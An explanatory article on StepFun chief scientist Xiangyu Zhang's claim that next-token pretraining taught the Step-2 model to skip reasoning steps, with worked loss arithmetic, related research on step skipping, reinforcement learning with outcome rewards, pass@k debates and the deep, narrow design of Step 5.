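# Xiangyu Zhang on the limits of next-token pretraining for mathematical reasoning

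## What Zhang reported about Step-2

Xiangyu Zhang (张祥雨) is the chief scientist of StepFun (阶跃星辰), a Shanghai company that trains large language models. Zhang is best known as a co-author of the 2015 paper on deep residual networks, or ResNet, which made it practical to train neural networks with more than a hundred layers. In 2025 Zhang said publicly that when StepFun scaled up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its model Step-2, multi-step mathematics did not reliably improve along with the model's other abilities. Zhang blamed the pretraining objective, arguing that a model that learns to predict the next piece of text also learns to leave out steps of reasoning, because the people who wrote the text left them out. The claim is only about pretraining alone. When Zhang made it, models with a further stage of training were already doing mathematics well.

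Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice president, founded StepFun in April 2023. According to 虎嗅网's *阶跃星辰* (2026), a history of the company on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, Zhang was the key figure on the algorithm side and came from Megvii, the computer vision firm that supplied most of StepFun's core algorithm team. An engineer who joined in December 2023 recalled being attracted because the company had its own processors and Zhang worked there. Houyi Li, who built and led StepFun's pretraining team, reported to Zhang. The remarks about Step-2 therefore come from someone with responsibility for pretraining at the company, and Zhang has kept returning to the subject. In December 2026, *反思“窄而深”* (郑, 2026) reported Zhang's view that making the network deeper had not by itself solved multi-step reasoning in StepFun's newest model, Step 5, either.

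StepFun previewed Step-2 at a developers' conference in Shanghai on 23 March 2024, describing it as a model with about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The company also released Step-1, a model on the scale of a hundred billion parameters. Step-2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer holds many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts. A small routing network picks a few experts for each piece of text, so the model uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. Step 5, for comparison, has about 600 billion parameters and uses about 27 billion at a time. Step-2's parameter count is therefore not directly comparable to that of a model that uses all its parameters for every word.

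The Step-2 preview came six months before OpenAI released o1, the first widely known "reasoning model", which was given extra training to work at length before answering. In early 2024 the common expectation was that models would improve mainly by getting larger. StepFun's Chinese name comes from the step function used in the earliest neural networks. 虎嗅网 connects the name's overtones of sudden, faster-than-linear growth with the industry's faith in scaling laws, the fitted formulas for how prediction loss falls as parameters and data grow. Such a company had no obvious motive to invent a disappointing result about scale.

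### Tokens, loss and written reasoning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A number or mathematical symbol is also a token or a short run of tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

Pretraining sets the parameters by running the model over a very large corpus of web pages, books, papers and code. At each position the model assigns a probability p to the token that in fact comes next, and the penalty at that position is −log p. The loss is the average of the penalties:

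L = −(1/T) Σ log p(next token | preceding text)

where T is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. Microsoft, in an article on its Rho-1 models, describes the usual routine in the same terms: compute the loss of each token, average, take the gradient (the direction in which each parameter should move to lower the loss) and update the parameters.

If a model gives the four tokens in a line of text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.9, the penalties, using natural logarithms, are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.11. The loss is their average, about 0.60. It would be zero if the model had given all four tokens a probability of 1. A token given a probability of one in a thousand has a penalty of 6.9. Because the logarithms add up, lowering the average penalty is the same as raising the probability the model gives to the exact text of the whole corpus.

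The loss formula averages over the whole corpus, and worked mathematics is normally a small part of that, so the loss can fall steadily without a steady gain in mathematics. The formula also has no term for whether a solution is correct. It measures how well the model predicts somebody else's solution, while a mathematics test usually has the model write its own and compares the final answer with the correct one.

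Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions of the same kind, so it is not yet much of an assistant. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies, on human preferences or, more recently, on problems with checkable answers. The public version of Step-2 had been through such later stages, but Zhang's complaint is about pretraining.

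Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Suppose a tank holds 240 litres, a pump removes 15 litres a minute for 6 minutes, and then a tap adds 8 litres a minute for 10 minutes. A model asked for the final volume can write that the pump removes 90 litres, leaving 150, and that the tap then adds 80, making 230. It can also write "230" straight away, in which case any calculation has to happen inside the network's layers. Researchers call this implicit reasoning.

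Step-skipping means moving from one line of a solution to a later one without writing the steps between. This affects what the model can calculate as well as how the solution looks. In the standard design, a network has a fixed number of layers and a token passes through each of them once, which limits how much calculation can go into any single token. Writing out the steps gives the model extra computation and a place to keep its results. Once it has written "150 remain", for example, every later token can use that figure. A model that skips steps gives up some of both benefits. This doesn't hurt a large model on the tank problem, but it may lead to a wrong answer on a competition problem with thirty dependent steps.

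### The account Zhang gave

Zhang gave this account in mid-2025, in a long Mandarin podcast interview with the technology journalist Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺). The circulating written versions are second-hand summaries, so their outline of the account is more reliable than their wording.

In that outline, Zhang describes a pattern that was baffling at the time. As StepFun's models grew, they became better at general conversation, knew more, and showed more of what the summaries call emotional intelligence, roughly a feel for what the other person wants. But their reasoning, especially in mathematics, improved at first, then levelled off, and then declined as the models grew further.

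The decline is more surprising than a plateau would have been. A plateau has many ordinary explanations, such as a test that has become too easy or a corpus with too little mathematics. A decline means that the larger model got some problems wrong that a smaller one got right, although it had learned more. Zhang's explanation was that the larger models were more likely to skip steps in their solutions. Zhang attributed this to next-token prediction itself, reasoning that human authors skip steps and a better predictor of human text will skip them too.

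An example with invented numbers shows that this explanation could at least produce a fall in scores. Suppose a smaller model solves a problem in ten written steps and gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. If errors are independent and never repaired, it reaches the right answer about 82 per cent of the time. A larger model that gets each of the same steps right 99 per cent of the time would succeed about 90 per cent of the time if it wrote all ten. But suppose it combines them into four larger steps, which are harder, and gets each one right 93 per cent of the time. Its success rate is then about 75 per cent, lower than the smaller model's purely because it combines steps that it could do more reliably one at a time.

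The arithmetic shows only that the explanation is coherent. Whether it describes what happened at StepFun depends on how often the larger models skipped and how much each skip hurt their performance, and the public account gives no figure for either.

The date of the interview also matters, because hindsight may have made Zhang's diagnosis more definite. He was speaking after o1, and after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its open reasoning model R1 in January 2025. By then researchers knew that further training on whole solutions could raise mathematics scores sharply, and an explanation that blames pretraining fits that later success very well. Hindsight is less likely to have affected the observation itself, since a team that tracks its models' scores would have noticed a drop whatever it later believed about the cause.

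### The measurements StepFun did not publish

StepFun has published no data for the comparison. The benchmark names, scores, model sizes and test conditions are all missing, and each would affect how strong Zhang's report is as evidence.

Showing a rise, a plateau and a fall takes at least three points on a curve, and realistically four or more. The March 2024 launch included only two sizes of language model, Step-1 and Step-2, so if the pattern is across model sizes, it must rest partly on internal models. If some of the points are instead snapshots of one model at different stages of training, the finding is about longer training, not larger models. The mixture-of-experts design is a further complication, because comparing such a model with one that uses all its parameters changes the architecture as well as the size.

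The meaning of a change in score depends on the benchmark's size and difficulty. Suppose the test had 500 problems and a model solved 60 per cent of them. The standard error of that score is about 2.2 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 3.1 if their results are independent. A three-point drop would be indistinguishable from luck, but a ten-point drop would not. Grade-school word problems take only a few steps, and good models were already close to the ceiling on them in 2024, so a flat curve there would mean little. A decline on long competition problems would be much more informative.

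Testing conditions may matter most for this explanation, because the number of steps a model writes depends heavily on the prompt. Most models write longer solutions when the prompt includes a few fully worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. A model trained further on terse replies will write shorter ones. StepFun has not made public whether it tested base models or trained assistants, or which prompts it used, so an outsider cannot tell whether the number of steps reflects pretraining, a later stage of training, or the test itself. It is also not public whether the smaller and larger models learned from the same corpus with the same share of mathematics.

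StepFun could have tested the diagnosis directly and fairly easily. It could have counted the steps in each model's solutions, compared the accuracy of full and abbreviated solutions to the same problems, and then made the largest model write out every step to see whether its score recovered. The team may well have done something like this, but no result is public.

The only outside measurement of Step-2 from the period neither confirms nor refutes Zhang's account. 虎嗅网 recounts that in November 2024 the model ranked fifth in the world and first among Chinese models on LiveBench, a benchmark whose maintainers keep replacing the questions so that models are less likely to have met them in training. That is a strong result for a start-up, and it shows that Step-2 was not simply a failed model. But the ranking averages mathematics with coding, language, instruction following and other skills,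 and it applies to the finished product after all its later training. A model that was strong in most things but disappointing in long mathematics for its size, as Zhang described Step-2, could have earned the same ranking.

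## Why predicting the next token could reward skipped steps

Zhang's explanation is that models skip steps because human authors do, and that this makes the models less accurate. Outsiders can examine this explanation without StepFun's data because it is a general claim about how the pretraining loss affects what models learn from written mathematics. Other researchers have tested parts of it on other models.

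### From omitted steps to wrong answers

To solve A × B × x × C − D/F = 0 for x, a beginner might move one quantity at a time and write four lines, while someone with practice writes two. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* and say people skip steps because of practice, lack of time and the wish to save mental effort. They add that a language model has no such motives. Zhang suggests that if a model skips steps, it learned to do so from its training text.

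Suppose, purely as an illustration, that at a certain point in a solution 60 per cent of the texts in the corpus jump ahead and 40 per cent write the next step. If a model gives the jump a probability s, its average penalty for that choice is

−0.6 ln s − 0.4 ln(1 − s)

which is lowest when s is 0.6. The penalty is then 0.673 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. A careful model that jumps only 5 per cent of the time has a penalty of 1.818 nats. Pretraining therefore penalises the careful model and pushes it towards jumping more often, even if all its answers are right.

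The same holds for whole solutions. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A model that gets all these probabilities right and samples tokens from them produces each kind of text as often as it appears in the corpus. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the most tempting defence of next-token prediction, since it shows that the method can in principle represent any text, including careful reasoning. But a model that perfectly predicts a corpus full of skipped steps would also skip steps as often as the human authors did.

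How much accuracy a model loses by skipping steps varies widely between tasks. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on solutions with every step written out, and then told it to solve the same problems in fewer steps. In an algebra task with unfamiliar symbols, it got 8.1 per cent right when it had to drop one step and 2.8 per cent when it had to drop two. A model allowed to write every step got 99.9 per cent of similar problems right. Accuracy fell far less when the task was adding numbers of up to three digits. After some extra training on shortened solutions, the model got 98.4 per cent right with one step missing and 82.6 per cent with two.

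Errors also accumulate along a solution. If each token has probability ε of being wrong, the chance that a model writes L tokens without a mistake is (1 − ε)^L. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that an error rate of 1 per cent gives about an 86 per cent chance of a mistake within 200 tokens.

In the earlier invented example, a larger model that gets single steps right 99 per cent of the time fell behind a smaller one, at 98 per cent, because it merged ten steps into four. It would also fall behind if it merged them into five jumps of two steps, each right 95 per cent of the time, so that 77.4 per cent of its answers were correct against the smaller model's 81.7. Merging doesn't lower the larger model's accuracy if each of these jumps is right at least 98.0 per cent of the time (0.99 squared). Below that rate it loses accuracy, but it falls behind the smaller model only if the rate drops below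 96.0 per cent (0.98 squared).

### Why a larger model would skip more

The argument so far predicts skipping in models of every size. Where 60 per cent of the texts skip steps, the best value of s is 0.6 regardless of the model's size, and the frequency of a common habit is fairly easy to learn. Zhang reported that skipping became worse as models grew, and explaining that increase requires a further premise.

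In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied a small version of the problem. They trained transformers, the standard network behind language models, to find the parity of 50 bits, each written as +1 or −1, which is the product of all the bits. A share p of the training examples showed the running product bit by bit, and the rest gave only the answer. The models were tested with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. With p at 0.75, they soon solved new problems perfectly, but with p at 0.25, their accuracy was still at chance after more than ten million examples.

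When the models instead sampled tokens from their own probabilities, they wrote out the running product in a share p of cases, the same share as in the training data. They got those cases right and half of the others by luck, so their accuracy was (1 + p)/2. At p = 0.25 that is 62.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under greedy decoding.

Tsilivis and colleagues explain why greedy decoding switched from failure to success at about p = 1/3. A written-out solution begins with the first bit. A model that cannot work out parity in one step treats a bare answer as equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the bare answer matches the first bit half the time. This makes the first bit the most likely opening token, with probability (1 + p)/2. The model then continues with probability 2p/(1 + p) or stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p). Continuing is more likely only if p is above 1/3, so below that,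 greedy decoding produces one token and stops. For multiplying large numbers, the switch came near p = 1/2.

Even a shallow transformer can represent parity, so model size was not the obstacle. But learning it from answers alone takes an impractical number of examples. On such a task, a larger model would skip steps as often as a smaller one and guess as badly, which fits a plateau in performance better than the decline Zhang described.

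Scores might fall as models grow because larger models fit each kind of text more closely. Imagine that half the texts are school workbooks, which skip a given step 30 per cent of the time, and half are research papers, which skip it 90 per cent of the time. A small model that cannot tell them apart skips the step 60 per cent of the time in both, with an average loss of 0.673 nats. A larger model that can tell them apart lowers its average loss to 0.468 nats by matching the rate in each. It then skips the step more often than the small model on problems that look like research mathematics, but less often on problems that look like homework. If this explains the decline, scores should fall only on tests that resemble terse writing.

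Greater computing power within a single pass could also matter, but only in combination with greedy decoding. In the tank problem, suppose 60 per cent of authors go straight to "230" and 40 per cent first write "90". A small model that cannot calculate the final volume in a single pass spreads the 60 per cent over many possible numbers, so "90" is the most likely token and the model writes the step. A larger model that is 70 per cent sure of the final volume gives "230" a probability of 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, slightly more than the 40 per cent for "90". It therefore skips the step, and is right only about 70 per cent of the time on a problem it could have solved almost perfectly in steps. With still more computing power, it would calculate the final volume reliably without the step, and its score would recover.

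This version of the argument best matches Zhang's account, because under it scores fall as models get larger, even with the same corpus and loss. It is also easy to test by having the models sample tokens from their predicted probabilities instead. Both would then jump 60 per cent of the time and the larger one would score higher, so the fall should disappear.

Small models merge steps as well. In *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) asked models to multiply two fractions and then, if the answer was right, to multiply the result by a third fraction. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, solved 57 per cent of the original problems. On the follow-up, it tended to write the product of all three numerators and try to evaluate that directly, instead of using its correct first result. Its score was 8 per cent when a problem counted as solved only if the follow-ups were right too.

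### Whether the text is at fault

On a rival view, models do skip steps, but because of the text, the prompt or the test. In the parity experiment, every run used the same loss formula, and the share of written-out solutions determined whether the model succeeded. Tsilivis and colleagues found something similar when they trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on grade-school word problems, only 5 per cent of which had written-out solutions. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on full solutions. The share may also matter in later training, since Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours from pretraining.

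Microsoft's Rho-1 models are older evidence for the same view. In *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) kept next-token prediction but counted the loss only on selected tokens. They first trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text, some of it written by GPT models. They then selected the tokens whose loss in the model being trained most exceeded their loss in the reference model. They kept 60 per cent of tokens for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 70 per cent for one with 7 billion.

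Both models continued their pretraining on mathematical web pages. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the smaller model scored 29.8 per cent, against 6.4 per cent with ordinary training on the same pages. The larger scored 66.9 per cent against 42.9. Next-token prediction can evidently teach much more mathematics from the same pages if it ignores some tokens. But Lin and colleagues did not count skipped steps, so the gain may have come from ignoring noise. Using a reference model also builds in a judgement about which text is worth learning, so one could fairly call it a change of objective.

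The prompt matters because a model predicts the next token given everything before it. Suppose that, among texts that open with two fully worked solutions, only 5 per cent jump at the next opportunity. After such an opening, a model that jumps 5 per cent of the time has a penalty of 0.199 nats, compared with 0.896 for one that jumps 60 per cent of the time. The careful model now has the lower loss, which would explain why worked examples in a prompt lead to longer solutions.

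Older base models show no decline when the prompt includes worked examples. Lin and colleagues list scores for three model families with extra pretraining on mathematics, all tested this way. MATH is a set of competition problems, harder than GSM8K.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva (2022) | 8 / 62 / 540 | 16.2 / 52.4 / 58.8 | 14.1 / 27.6 / 33.6 |
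| Llemma (2023) | 7 / 34 | 38.8 / 54.2 | 17.2 / 23.0 |
| InternLM2-Math (2024) | 7 / 20 | 41.8 / 65.4 | 14.4 / 30.0 |

Every score rises with model size. The largest Minerva model scored best in its family, even though its extra training covered only 26 billion tokens, compared with 164 billion for the smallest. These results are evidence against the claim that larger base models generally do worse at mathematics. They don't rule out a decline that appears only without worked examples, or only on longer problems.

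Mathematical skill also grows during ordinary pretraining. Mishra and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates problems for 44 skills in the American curriculum from kindergarten to eighth grade, and tested snapshots of Pythia, a model with 12 billion parameters. The model learned to add and subtract within five early, and to handle simple expressions with exponents, a sixth-grade skill, about halfway through training. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) reports that they saw a similar order in snapshots of Ai2's open model Olmo, although the training data was not in that order. Most of these problems need only a few steps, so they cannot show whether long solutions suffer. *EvoLM*, another recent project, trained more than 100 models of 1 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and found diminishing returns from excessive pretraining, which would explain a plateau in skill but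 not a decline.

Better text may not fully solve the problem, however. Liu and colleagues found that models trained only on full solutions wrote too few steps on problems harder than those in training, and got them wrong. The models could not have copied this habit from the training solutions, which left nothing out. Skipping steps was also not harmful in itself. The researchers had the model generate shorter solutions, kept the correct ones and trained on them together with the full solutions. After five rounds, accuracy on moderately harder algebra rose from 85.9 to 90.7 per cent, while the average number of steps fell from 4.79 to 4.05. The model had already skipped these steps successfully, unlike the steps that human authors leave out to suit human readers.

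Bachmann and Nagarajan found a failure that comes from the training procedure. They gave models a star-shaped graph, with several paths leading out from a centre, and asked for the path to a given end point. Only the first move away from the centre takes planning. After that, a model can find each node by looking up which one follows the last. During training the model always sees the correct earlier nodes, so it quickly learns the lookup and gets very little training signal for the first move. After training on 200,000 graphs, the models fitted their training data perfectly, but on new graphs with d paths they were correct about one time in d, no better than choosing a path at random.

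Two changes helped, one to the text and one to the training objective. Writing the path backwards, from the end point to the centre, let even models trained from scratch solve the task. Keeping the original order but hiding the earlier nodes, so that the model had to predict the whole path at once, worked on some of the easier graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that, in the original order, the first step from the centre depends on reasoning that the text does not supply beforehand. Published proofs often omit such reasoning too. A proof may open with "let δ = ε/7" because its author worked backwards and found the 7 at the end, but a model has to learn to predict that opening line without being shown the work.

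### An experiment that would separate the two views

Researchers could train models of several sizes, say 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters, on two corpora with the same problems, answers and general text. The solutions would include every step in one corpus and omit steps at known points in the other, as published solutions do. Complete solutions are longer, so the comparison would need one set of runs with equal numbers of problems and another with equal numbers of tokens.

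The tests should use new problems, including some longer than any in training, because a model can reproduce memorised steps without being able to solve anything new. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) draws that distinction for fine-tuned models. At each known point, the researchers would record whether the model jumped and whether its result was right. They would do this with and without worked examples in the prompt, and with both greedy and random decoding.

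Zhang's explanation holds only if larger models trained on the corpus with omissions skip steps more often and lose accuracy as a result. If models of the same sizes improve steadily on the written-out corpus, the omissions cause the decline, and next-token prediction works well enough with better text. If the larger models lose accuracy on the written-out corpus too, better text is not enough, and the objective becomes the most likely cause. If accuracy falls only under greedy decoding or without worked examples, a base model can still solve the problems in steps, and StepFun's testing method could account for much of the decline.

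## Why Zhang turned to reinforcement learning

If pretraining teaches a model to leave out steps because human authors do, an obvious remedy is reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, which trains the model on whether its own answers are right. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely. This requires no human solutions to copy, so the model is no longer trained to imitate the habits of human authors.

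### How a reward for the answer changes the steps

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct. Each correct solution earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average, which leaves +0.75 for a correct solution and −0.25 for a wrong one, and then moves the parameters in the direction

Σ (R − average R) × ∇ log p(solution)

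where R is a solution's reward, p(solution) is the probability the model gives to that whole text, and ∇ marks the change in parameters that would raise it fastest. Every token in a correct solution gets the same push, including tokens that contributed nothing. Over many problems the useful ones gain most, because they turn up more often in correct solutions.

In the earlier invented example, the larger model solves the ten-step problem 90.4 per cent of the time if it writes every step and 77.4 per cent if it merges them into five jumps. Suppose that after pretraining it writes every step in 40 per cent of its solutions, as its training texts do. More pretraining on the same texts would leave that share at 40 per cent. In a simplified form of reinforcement learning, researchers keep only the correct solutions and train the model to imitate them. After one round the share of full solutions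 rises to 43.8 per cent, because full solutions are more often correct. If the two success rates stay the same, the share passes 90 per cent after 17 rounds.

This assumes that written steps carry no penalty. In practice, every token takes computing time, and developers often build a length penalty into the reward. With a penalty c for each written step, a full solution earns an average reward of 0.904 − 10c and an abbreviated one 0.774 − 5c, so the full solution earns more only while c is below about 0.026. Above that, reinforcement learning trains the model to skip steps, which leads to more wrong answers. A discount factor, which multiplies the final reward by a number slightly below 1 for every token, has a similar effect. If each written step takes 20 tokens, the full solution earns more than the abbreviated one with a factor of 0.999 but less with 0.998.

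In a parity experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues, reinforcement learning after next-token prediction let transformers solve the task even when written-out solutions were rare in the earlier training data, and responses grew longer as accuracy rose. Because bare answers were right only half the time, keeping only correct responses would raise a 25 per cent share of written-out solutions to 40 per cent in a single round, enough for greedy decoding to succeed.

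The method works poorly on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, about 92 per cent of its batches of eight contain no correct solution. All eight rewards then equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the batch. Training on outcome rewards therefore requires a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

### StepFun's change of course

In July 2024 StepFun's chief executive, Jiang Daxin, still expected progress to come from larger models. At a side event of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where StepFun officially launched Step-2, Jiang predicted that language models would eventually reach hundreds of trillions of parameters, hundreds of times as many as Step-2 had. According to The Star's *Chinese AI can benefit from bigger models, more data, says startup founder*, Jiang thought that OpenAI's successive GPT models and American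 companies' spending on supercomputing centres had validated the scaling laws. Jiang named data, staff and the return on investment as obstacles.

Two months later, days after OpenAI released o1, Jiang spoke at a round table at the Apsara Conference, which Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups* gives in English. He said that next-token prediction itself had confined GPT models to "System 1", a psychological term for fast, instinctive thinking, and that o1 had gained the slow, deliberate "System 2" by adding reinforcement learning. In his account, GPT-4 could break a problem into steps but followed a single path through them, while o1 could explore several paths, notice its errors and try again. He also saw in o1 a new direction for scaling, since earlier successes of reinforcement learning, such as the Go program AlphaGo, had each covered one narrow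 task.

Failing to backtrack is a separate problem from the skipped steps Zhang complains about, since a model could write out every step and still never go back to correct a mistake. Summaries of Zhang's 2025 interview include both ideas. They report Zhang saying that o1-style training brings out a chain of thought that can turn back at key points, retry and take another branch, so that the reasoning looks more like a graph than a line. Models also learn this poorly from next-token prediction, because published solutions leave out false starts as well as steps. Rewarding the answer encourages a model to write out both whenever they help.

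Step-2's role in the turn is unclear. Jiang's case at the round table was based on o1, which StepFun had tried on numerous queries, and a company that had seen no trouble with its own model could have drawn the same conclusion. The participants did not treat the new method as finished. Zhu Jun, chief scientist of the Chinese company Shengshu AI, said that supervising each reasoning step requires expert annotators and is much harder than checking the outcome. Zhu added that rewards are straightforward for theorem proving and coding but ambiguous for open-ended work.

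By May 2025, Jiang listed reinforcement learning on pretrained models first among StepFun's three technical directions. Jiang also promised a reasoning model called Step R1 within two to three months, according to *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments* (Zhang Xinyue, 2025), a report on the news site TMTPost. The plan added a training stage and kept pretraining as the foundation.

StepFun researchers had by then published a simple version of the method. Jingcheng Hu and colleagues (2025), including Xiangyu Zhang and Jiang, applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The team used a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, with a discount factor of 1, so a long correct solution earned as much as a short one. They also dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the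 base model.

Their largest run started from Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model. It reached 48.1 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems, and 92.2 per cent on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. DeepSeek's comparable model, trained from the same base, had scored 47.0 and 91.6. Those gaps are too small to matter, but Hu and colleagues needed only about a tenth as many training steps. Responses grew longer during training, and larger base models ended with higher scores, across sizes from half a billion to 32 billion parameters.

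The increase in response length fits Zhang's account only loosely. Longer responses may contain more checking and more second attempts without skipping fewer steps, and the researchers did not count skipped steps. The base models were also Alibaba's, so the experiment cannot show whether the same training would have fixed Step-2.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) raised the main objection to crediting reinforcement learning with new mathematical ability. They compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability q per attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

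Pass@1 and pass@k can rank two models in opposite orders. On a test of two problems, for example, a base model might solve one 20 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the easier one 90 per cent of the time and the harder one never. Its average on a single attempt rises from 11 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts, though, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

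Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families and training algorithms. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one comparison on AIME 2024, the base model solved every problem the trained model did, plus four more. The base models also already gave a fair probability to the trained models' solutions. On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose good solutions it could already write, and the model loses some rarer ones.

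With enough attempts, however, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions among the base models' successes on hard problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems, even at large k. The result depends on how well the judging model spots errors, but it suggests that plain pass@k overstates how well base models reason.

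Another reply is that most reinforcement learning runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training penalised the model for drifting from a reference model, which they periodically reset so that learning could continue. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest.

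The result applies only partly to Zhang's claim. The ProRL team started with a model that had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, rather than a base model. On some mathematics benchmarks, the team found the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues, with little or no gain at large k. The clearest new abilities were in logic puzzles. For short training runs in mathematics, the evidence still leans towards Yue and colleagues, but the size of the effect is uncertain because models can get answers right by luck.

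If they are right, pretraining had already taught the models to write good solutions, but the models wrote them too rarely. This fits the argument about skipped steps, because a model that skips a step 60 per cent of the time still writes it the other 40. Scaling up pretraining could then also improve a model's mathematics in a way that a single attempt would not reveal. If long training does create new ability, Zhang's case against pretraining alone becomes stronger, because some of what the model lacks is then absent from its predictions. StepFun could check which applies to its own models by giving the smaller and larger base models several hundred attempts at each problem. If a larger model did worse on one attempt but better on several hundred, it would still have the ability to solve the problems but would be less likely to do so on any one attempt.

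### Step 5 and reasoning inside the network

Writing everything out takes a lot of computation, particularly for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by calling tools and reading the results. StepFun built its next flagship, Step 5, for agents. 高 (2026), in *阶跃星辰发布旗舰模型Step 5 Preview*, reported the preview version on 20 September 2026, with a context of a million tokens. The final version followed on 1 December. The network is "narrow and deep", meaning it has many layers, each handling a relatively small set of numbers per token. 市象 (2026), in *阶跃杀回第一梯队，Agent开始算总账*, puts the depth at 92 layers and calls that aggressive for a model of this class. Very deep networks are prone to exploding values and sudden spikes in the gradient, so StepFun had to adapt the training to keep it stable.

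Zhang explained the design at Tsinghua University the day after the release. 郑 reports that the aim was token efficiency, meaning the same reasoning ability with a shorter written chain. In theory, a deeper network can do more implicit reasoning before it produces each token, so it needs to write less. Zhang had earlier blamed mathematical failures on skipped steps, but merging steps doesn't reduce accuracy if the network makes each larger step reliably enough. In that case, even a tiny penalty for length is enough to favor merging them.

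Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, found that the final version used 53 per cent fewer output tokens per task than the preview, on a weighted average, and cost 36 per cent less. Depth cannot explain that drop, because 甲子光年's *阶跃下一代基模已完成预训练，张祥雨解答Step 5高效率背后技术思考* (2026) reports that the two versions have the same architecture and number of parameters. Artificial Analysis also gave Step 5 an overall score of 40, 11 points above the preview. 市象 had reported a score of 44 for the preview in September, so the index had presumably changed since then, and the September score is not comparable with the later ones.

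Zhang said that adding depth alone had not really solved multi-step reasoning either. He attributed much of the efficiency to good data in the later stages of training and conceded that there was no clear causal evidence that depth saves tokens. To get such evidence, StepFun would have to train a shallow, wide model and a deep, narrow one of equal size on the same data, including in the later stages, and compare how many tokens each needs per solved problem.

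There is reason to expect only modest gains from making the network deeper. Each token that Step 5 writes and reads back gives it another pass through all 92 layers, so one more token adds as many successive stages of calculation as doubling the network's depth, although a single token can carry only a little information from one pass to the next.

For a future model, Zhang suggested looped layers with intermediate supervision. A looped network passes its internal values through the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. Ordinary end-to-end training scores only the final prediction, so the network may find a shortcut that doesn't use the extra passes. Zhang would gradually increase the depth of calculation during training and add intermediate training signals so that the model learns to use that depth. In the earlier tank problem, one could train the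 first pass to produce the 90 litres removed, the second the 150 remaining and the third the final 230. Texts that leave out steps don't supply these targets, so developers would probably need solutions written in full, by people or by another model.

StepFun still does large-scale pretraining. 甲子光年 reports that the company has finished pretraining its next base model and has published curves of its loss and gradient size. The loss curve indicates that the run had no unplanned rollbacks to an earlier state. But if Zhang was right about Step-2, a smoothly falling loss does not guarantee that the new model will be better at long mathematical reasoning before further training.

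### StepFun's mathematics results in 2026

StepFun's most striking published results in mathematics came early in 2026, from models that produce long outputs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of which it uses at a time. The team trained it with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and on preference judgements for replies that a program cannot mark. In large training runs, a model often learns from solutions written by a slightly older copy of itself, which can make training unstable. The team therefore discarded samples whose probability differed too much between the two copies. In February the model scored 85.4 per cent on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems with short answers.

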